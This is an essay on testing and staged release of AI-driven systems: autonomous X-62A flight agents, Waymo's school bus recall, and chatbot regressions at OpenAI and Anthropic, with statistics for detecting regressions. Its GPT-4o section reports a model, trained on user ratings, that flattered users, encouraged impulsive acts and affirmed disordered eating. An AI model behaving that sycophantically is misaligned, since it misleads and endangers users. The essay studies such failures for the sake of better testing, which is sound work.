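Safe flights with an immature agent are useful because they show where the simulation was wrong. After the first X-62A flights, the ACE programme manager said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major issues. DARPA didn't say what the differences were.

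A project with a small unmanned interceptor has published more detail. Its first flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the system that located the target was at fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that they separated the two by giving the controller a virtual target whose position it received directly. The controller could intercept this target, so most of its training had carried over. Training differed from flight in two ways. The aircraft had received data 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights, compared with 40 to 50 in training. Each simulated engagement had also ended at the target, so the training never covered what to do next. In three of six real engagements with a stationary target, the aircraft flew through it and then turned violently to find it again.

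The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin studied the same problem on the X-62A in 2025, in a project called Have Remy. The agents had to evade simulated surface-to-air missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The idea is that an agent that can handle many slightly inaccurate versions of an aircraft will probably handle the real one. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights.

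The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most manoeuvres matched what the crew had seen in the simulator, but some were unlike anything a fighter pilot would do. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre was within the limits, and it is hard to judge from one example whether it was a clever evasion or a quirk of training.

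Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says that engineers could recreate an agent's real behaviour in simulation, correct it and send an update to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the team repeated this cycle many times or flew a single series of tests. Lockheed Martin also tested monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. This could be very valuable because it would quantify how well the simulation carried over to flight, but the company hasn't published the results.

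The participants agreed that the transfer had worked, but stressed that they weren't measuring how often the agents escaped, partly because some scenarios were impossible to survive. The head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works told reporters that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way" (Defense One (2026)), but no published evasion rate supports a broader claim. One of the testers expects the project's main product to be a standard method for training and evaluating such agents. That method could cover reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's 2024 test manual excludes.

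### Replacing supplied data with a sensor

The early X-62A tests also didn't require the agent to find its opponent, which it would have to do in real combat. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that the two jets exchanged data throughout the 2023 dogfights. Search makes the same criticism and estimates that the agent received fewer than 100 numbers describing the other aircraft, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Those sensors also make mistakes. An infrared camera can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky, and a warning receiver can report a threat that isn't there.

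The HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026 began to close this gap. The X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracked a real T-38 training jet, and the agent used the pod's data to steer into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, which followed three months of integration and ground testing.

This is a real advance on supplied data, but Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod and trained the agent, doesn't say how many attempts the 27 intercepts took or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Succeeding on all 27 attempts would be impressive, but 27 intercepts in 60 attempts would suggest that the agent or the pod often failed.

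### Safe to test, but good at the job?

The commandant of the Test Pilot School told Prince that testers can use the X-62A to try out "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without really endangering the crew. The record supports him. This is a considerable achievement because it lets testers learn from real flights when conventional rules would have kept the software on the ground.

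Passing the Guardrails tests doesn't show that an agent can fight well, however. An agent that flew gentle, level circles at 21,000 feet, well inside the geofence, would satisfy every limit in the tests but lose every dogfight. The results of the 2023 dogfights are classified. In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop, but it isn't clear whether he meant live or simulated fights.

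Frequent updates make skill harder to measure because testers can't simply apply an agent's earlier results to its retrained version. Have Remy's 100 or so test points, divided among at least five agents, come to about 20 each. Even if an agent succeeded on all 20, that would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 14%, and an update halfway through would leave less evidence for either version. To measure how well an agent fights, testers eventually have to stop updating it long enough to collect the data.

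Run-time assurance also works only for limits that engineers can write down and the aircraft can sense. An altitude floor is ideal, because it is one number and every aircraft carries an altimeter. A rule to keep clear of another aircraft is just as easy to write down, but checking it requires that aircraft's position. A friendly jet can transmit its position, as in 2023, but an enemy won't. The Department of Defense says the ACE team also trained and tested its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. Those rules are partly geometric, so a monitor could check them if it had everyone's position. A monitor can't enforce "fire only at hostile aircraft" unless engineers first solve the identification problem that troubled Project Maven.

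The backup manoeuvre must be safe, and whether it is depends on the surroundings. A level turn is a good backup in reserved airspace over the California desert. In combat it could carry the aircraft into the path of a missile, and an altitude floor could stop an agent from diving to escape one. Engineers would have to rank the dangers and accept that the system will sometimes expose the aircraft to a smaller one to avoid a larger one.

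The Air Force has since begun moving these tests to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The jet's core software was unchanged, and the pilot could take over with a switch. The combat drones that the Air Force hopes to field by 2030 will have no pilot aboard, so their automatic limits will also have to replace the safety pilot, including in situations the designers did not anticipate.

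## Driverless taxis, road miles and repeated software recalls

The X-62A's agents flew in reserved airspace with a pilot ready to take over, but driverless taxis share ordinary streets with the public and have nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has done most of its driverless driving in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It has far more road experience than any test programme could collect before launch, but it keeps changing the software that did the driving.

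### How many miles would be enough?

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so showing that a fleet causes fewer of them takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* formula for a run without failures, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that.

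A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive the required 275 million or so miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take nearly 9 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety before release.

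A company can collect miles much faster once it carries passengers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total without a human driver at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. The June total is close to 275 million, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage still too low for the result to be statistically significant.

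The formula also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. One Waymo release was in broad use for about nine weeks from mid-September 2025, and the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the human rate. Waymo would have replaced the software long before it had enough evidence about deaths.

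Combining all releases gives a much larger sample, but the current release could be worse than average. Developers therefore tend to argue in stages, using a good record in limited service to justify somewhat wider service. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable. Because some early claims will be wrong, they offer a statistical method for limiting the risk.

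### Waymo's record against human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published for its 271.3 million miles. The intervals use an exact Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, and ignore any uncertainty in the human figure.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
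|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts every injury crash in which its taxi made contact, regardless of fault, unless the taxi was legally parked. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions fell the most, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end injury crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88, so they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

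The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a typical crash involves about 1.8 vehicles but a taxi company counts only its own. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after Waymo's commercial launch in San Francisco, its taxis spent so much time in busy areas that the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county's.

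The researchers also raise the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of these crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.56 in Phoenix, yet it reports a bigger reduction compared with human drivers in Atlanta (87%, versus 71% in Phoenix) because the human crash rate there is more than three times as high. A city's percentage therefore depends as much on its human crash rate as on Waymo's. The mileage data also can't be corrected for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

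Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with a stricter benchmark, drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

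Waymo's staff produced most of this evidence. Peer reviewers have checked the methods, which follow *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the data. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, still call for independent oversight, and point out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, although this method can't measure how often crashes happen.

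The reduction in injuries is too large for any of these objections to explain away, but it is weaker evidence about the latest software. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of Waymo's miles were on other versions. Waymo answers that splitting the data by version would reduce statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature.

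That answer is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it doesn't help much with judging a single update. If a release doubled the injury crash rate for 18 million miles, it would cause about 12 extra crashes but raise the pooled rate only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. Looking at the release separately would reveal a doubling fairly quickly, but a 50% increase, from 12 crashes to 18, could easily be chance.

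### The school bus recall

A fault that causes no crashes doesn't appear in these statistics. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading and to stay stopped while its signals are on. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving past such buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its taxis failed to stay stopped for school buses. The taxis already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A taxi waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The new predictions may have been better on average, but they caused this failure in combination with the old feature, which engineers hadn't changed.

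Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. On the same day, a taxi in Atlanta passed a bus by driving around its front, near children who were getting off. A media report about the incident led the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that other cases were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

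Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. But Austin's school district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, kept recording violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reported 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a taxi drove on just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

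Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some taxis didn't have the updates until 17 November, so those five aren't clear evidence that the fix failed. A violation on 1 December is much clearer evidence. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school police statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

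Waymo decided the next day to issue a recall, and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the November update, which every taxi already had. The update and the recall were therefore the same fix, which the recall put on the public record, although Koopman counts them as two failed fixes.

The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park in early December for a four-hour test with two taxis. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the test, and a total of 24 by mid-January 2026.

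One of the January violations had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty taxi stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the software was right to stop and ask.

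Five human drivers passed the same bus. Austin's cameras record more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. Koopman calculates that 24 violations by about 200 taxis is 12 per 100 vehicles, compared with about 1 per 100 for cars with human drivers. Each taxi was driving about 650 miles a week, perhaps three times as far as a private car, so this comparison overstates the difference, but correcting for distance doesn't remove it. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but no figure has been made public.

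NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a new one into whether the fix was adequate. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

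Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). In Austin alone, its taxis averaged 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. If cameras and police are still catching every violation, the absence of citations is strong evidence that the taxis have improved, though it doesn't show which change was responsible.

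### Limiting where the taxis drive

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the company could guarantee that its taxis would obey the law. Waymo refused, citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries and saying that its performance around school buses had materially improved, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

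Koopman argues that a good average does not excuse a taxi's failure in a clear-cut situation that a careful driver would handle. He says that, until it had a proven fix, Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating conditions and avoided them, for example by using published bus stop times and locations.

Waymo did restrict its taxis after two later faults. In May, it disclosed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its taxis might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In July, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because taxis could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, and it restricted freeway driving. A restriction loses the company some business, but it works immediately and doesn't depend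 on engineers having understood the fault. Restricting the taxis in the same way would have protected Austin's students in November 2025.

### How a developer tests a new release

Ordinary test driving could easily have missed the school bus fault. If Austin's 200 taxis each drove 650 miles a week, 1.5 violations a week would equal about one per 90,000 miles. A 90,000-mile road test in the same conditions would have had a 37% chance of producing none, and cars tested during the summer holidays would have met almost no school buses.

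Developers therefore build libraries of scenarios and run each new release through them in simulation. A scenario specifies the road layout, where everyone starts, how the other road users behave and what counts as a pass. Developers take scenarios from their own drives, crash reports and engineers' lists of hazards, then vary the details. For a school bus, they might change the direction of approach, the lighting, the lamps' flashing pattern and how long the stop arm stays out.

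When a scenario ends can matter as much as any of these. The August release would have passed a scenario that ended once the taxi had stopped, because the taxi moved off later. To find the fault, the simulation had to keep running until the bus pulled in its stop arm. The recall report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, so it isn't clear whether Waymo lacked a scenario that ran that long or had one that failed to reproduce the fault.

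Many scenarios start as a replay of a logged drive, in which engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the new software and compare its decisions with what the taxi did. Suppose a taxi waited 20 seconds for a school bus in the recording, but the new release moves off after eight. From then on, engineers can't use the recording because it shows the view from a stationary taxi. The simulator has to generate what the moving taxi would see and how everyone nearby would react. Engineers can still tell that the taxi broke the law, since the bus's stop arm was out at eight seconds. They can be much less certain whether it would have hit a child, because that depends on the simulator's model of how children move.

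Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Software that obeys speed limits and isn't impaired by alcohol wouldn't start many of these conflicts, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The 82% figure measures how well the software reacts to a conflict someone else started, though it depends on how accurate the reconstructions were.

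Closed-course tests use real vehicles and dummies on private ground, so they can check braking, sensors and the simulation itself. But they are slow, which limits how much they can prove. If the taxis had behaved correctly at 50 out of 50 staged bus stops in the Austin car park, the result would have supported only the claim that they fail less than about 6% of the time.

The developer then releases the software to a few vehicles before the rest. If 5% of a fleet of 3,000 taxis got an update first, those 150 taxis would drive about 100,000 miles in a week. At Austin's rate, they would pass about one school bus illegally, and the developer would learn of it only if somebody noticed. Waymo released the August software in stages too, but the first case it knows of came after the release was in broad use.

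In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Tests of collision avoidance usually end at impact and can miss what the vehicle does next, so Cruise also needed test scenarios that began with a person under the car.

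Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Regulators depend heavily on such reports, and the federal reporting order covers only crashes. Companies don't have to report a taxi that passes a school bus without touching anyone, so the Atlanta news report and the Austin cameras supplied evidence that the federal reporting system wasn't designed to collect. The cameras were especially useful because Waymo had no control over what they recorded.

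Waymo brings its own evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its main claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, the company lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each, and uses simulations, track tests and other results to show that a release meets them. It later uses crash rates from the road to help check whether the process is working.

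Koopman says the school bus violations make this argument collapse. He goes too far on the claim that the taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, because the violations don't affect the crash records that support it. He is right about the claim that Waymo's tests will catch a release that loses an ability the taxis used to have. The August release got through those tests, and so did a fix aimed at that one fault.

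An assurance case can also include retest triggers, which are conditions set in advance that oblige the developer to test again. Two school bus violations within a week would be a sensible trigger. Waymo's first known incident was on 22 September, and the first related citation was for an incident on 25 September. If somebody had connected the two, this trigger could have prompted a retest five weeks before the company decided to send out a fix.

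## Two chatbot failures that pre-release tests missed

Waymo's faults left definite evidence, such as a crash report or a camera recording of a taxi passing a school bus, but a chatbot that starts giving worse answers usually doesn't. The answers still read fluently, and the first people to notice may be users who remember how it behaved the week before. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, worse. Both then published accounts of why their tests had missed the problem.

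### The update that flattered its users

ChatGPT was running on a language model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and tested that.

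The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

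OpenAI ran four main kinds of checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between staff and the model | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
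| A/B test | Ratings and usage from a small number of users who got the new model | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but none of the release tests measured it. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but the company released it because its test results were good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger. The reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

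By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. The training and the test both relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, so a model trained to get them was likely to do well on the test. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Immediate ratings can't measure whether someone who enjoys flattery today will be worse off for it in a month.

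The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but it is hard to know how seriously the company should have taken it, because it doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. Volunteers will try some models before their general release. Unlike the sycophancy tests, the blocking rule could catch a fault that OpenAI doesn't yet know about, but only if managers are willing to hold back a model with good scores.

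### Three faults beneath an unchanged model

In Anthropic's case, nobody had retrained the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then picks one, usually at random from among the likelier ones. The work is spread over many chips and servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traces the bad answers to three faults in this surrounding machinery:

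- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September.
- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.
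- **Lost tokens.** New token-selection code, released on 25 or 26 August (the report gives both dates), exposed a bug in the approximate method that one type of chip used to find the likeliest tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code there on 4 September. It suspected the same fault in two other models.

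Anthropic does not say what share of requests the second and third faults affected. For the first, more people noticed the fault than its share of requests suggests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others got none.

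The third fault began with rounding. Two parts of the calculation used different precision and could differ on which token was most likely, so the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they thought new code had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a worse bug. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the chips handled together and whether debugging tools were on.

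Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging probably also hid it. Suppose a working server answers 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong server answers 70% correctly. The overall score then falls by only 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, and by 3.2 points if 16% do.

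Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

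Anthropic responded by writing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also added a pre-release test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

### Telling a worse version from an unlucky run

A tester can ask a language model the same question twice and get a right answer and a wrong one. Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove this variation, even though it makes the software always pick the most likely token. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch. They cite work in which changes that should have made no difference shifted accuracy by up to 9% in reasoning models,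 which work through a problem in writing before answering.

Testers therefore need to know how much a model's scores vary when the model hasn't changed. One way to find out is to take two samples of answers from the same version and compare them as if they came from different versions, which Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a null test. If the two scores often differ by two points, a two-point gap between an old version and a new one is weak evidence that the model changed. Chance variation also affects published rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on a standard knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance.

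Suppose the old version answers 90% of questions correctly, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 88%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the fall if it is real. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of trials:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.90 − 0.88)²

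The developer would need about 3,800 independent trials of each version to detect the fall. With 400 trials each, the chance of detecting it would be only about 15%. A one-point fall would require nearly 15,000 trials per version, and the 0.16-point fall in the server example would require more than half a million.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking the same 100 questions 38 times gives a good estimate of how the model does on those questions, but much less information about how it does on others. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of most questions but counts each group as one unit, because the answers within a group tend to agree.

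Paired comparison makes better use of the questions. The tester gives both versions the same questions and looks only at those that only one version answers correctly. Suppose that, in a set of 2,000 questions, only the old version is right on 120 and only the new version is right on 80. If the versions were equally good, each of these 200 questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the new version losing 120 or more would be about 0.3%. A tester who treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would calculate about 2% from the same scores, which is much weaker evidence.

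A paired test needs about 1,960 questions to detect the two-point fall if the versions disagree on 10% of questions, and about 780 if they disagree on 4%. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions the versions are unlikely to disagree on. They found they could cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. Their method, based on a test Quinn McNemar published in 1947, detected falls as small as 0.3%.

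None of this would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI's questions didn't measure it. A paired test of two model versions also wouldn't have found Anthropic's routing fault, because the model was the same before and after the fault began.

### When another model does the grading

Testers can automatically check a sum or a computer program, but not whether advice is flattering. Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often have another language model grade them. Badagi and colleagues recommend using fixed rules wherever they are enough, such as for checking that an answer has the required format, and using the model judge only for questions of meaning.

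A judge makes mistakes, but Kaplan argues that many of them cancel out when the same judge grades both versions, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Sycophancy could easily fall within them, because a judge that also favors agreeable answers may give flattery high marks.

Even when a judge's error rates are constant, its errors shrink the difference that testers are trying to measure. If a judge overlooks 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, a rise in the true share of bad answers from 10% to 12% is measured as a rise from 12.5% to 14%. Detecting that smaller change takes about 8,000 trials per version instead of 3,800. In Kaplan's experiments, however, most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the judge, so money was better spent on more questions than on a better judge.

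Agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that either is right. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between two judge models' scores, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers identically. But the comparison didn't include human preferences, and two models that both overrate flattering answers would also agree. To find such errors, testers need people to grade a random sample of the answers.

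A judge supplied by an outside company can also change without notice, which may change the score even though the tested model has stayed the same. A tester can guard against this by keeping old answers and having the current judge regrade them alongside the new ones.

### Releasing to a few users first

Chatbot developers can release a new version in stages, as Waymo does, and give it to more users only if it does at least as well as the old one. They should choose the first users at random, because volunteers may use the chatbot differently from everyone else. They should also assign versions by user rather than by message, because each conversation should stay on one version and ratings from the same user aren't independent.

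OpenAI and Anthropic both released to small groups first, so a staged release isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's test group liked the flattery. An operational change that nobody thought of as a new version of Claude made Anthropic's routing fault much worse. A staged release works only if the developer measures something that the fault affects, stages server and prompt changes too, and waits long enough for slow problems to appear.

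Tests on the live service cover faults that arise after release. Throughout the day, the developer sends known questions through the same route as customers' requests and compares the scores with a baseline. Recording which server and type of chip produced each answer helps. In the example where 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, 1,000 test questions would produce only about eight answers from those servers, too few to noticeably change the average score. Testing each kind of server separately would reveal the 20-point gap with about 60 questions on each.

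OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, after users complained that its programming tool Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions, but it found no single large cause. Some of the decline may have come from the way people used the tool, since performance fell when the model had to summarise its earlier work repeatedly in long conversations.

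A narrow test can be far more sensitive than a general score. A working chatbot almost never puts Thai characters in an answer to an ordinary English question, so even one or two cases are suspicious. If a fault put them in one answer in 1,000, a test of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer.

When a test or a complaint reveals a problem, the fastest remedy is usually rollback, a return to the earlier version. Like Waymo's driving restrictions, it works before engineers understand the fault. Anthropic withdrew its new token-selection code from Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the bug there. But the developer must have kept the whole earlier setup, including prompts, settings and workarounds. Restoring only the model would not have helped Claude's users in 2025, because the model had never changed.

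### Did the new checks catch the next faults?

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's tests had again missed most of the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code and related products.

The first failure began on 4 March, when Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to make it faster. The company's tests had correctly shown a slight loss of quality, but it misjudged what users would prefer and reversed the change on 7 April.

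A bug introduced on 26 March affected how Claude's old reasoning was deleted. Anthropic meant to delete it once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it at every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost its reasons for earlier actions. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use. Many employees used different builds of the product from customers, according to InfoQ (2026), and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

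On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Then one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but chance is less likely here because the same drop appeared with two different models.

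The checks promised in 2025 therefore didn't prevent these faults, and users' reports again exposed them. Those checks were aimed at the servers, while the new faults lay in the product built on top. Anthropic was able to confirm immediately that the underlying service for running the models was unaffected. The 2025 checks may have helped with that, but the company doesn't say so. Anthropic has since promised to run broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the same build as the public. For any change that might reduce quality, it has also promised gradual releases and "soak" periods, in which it waits and watches before going further.

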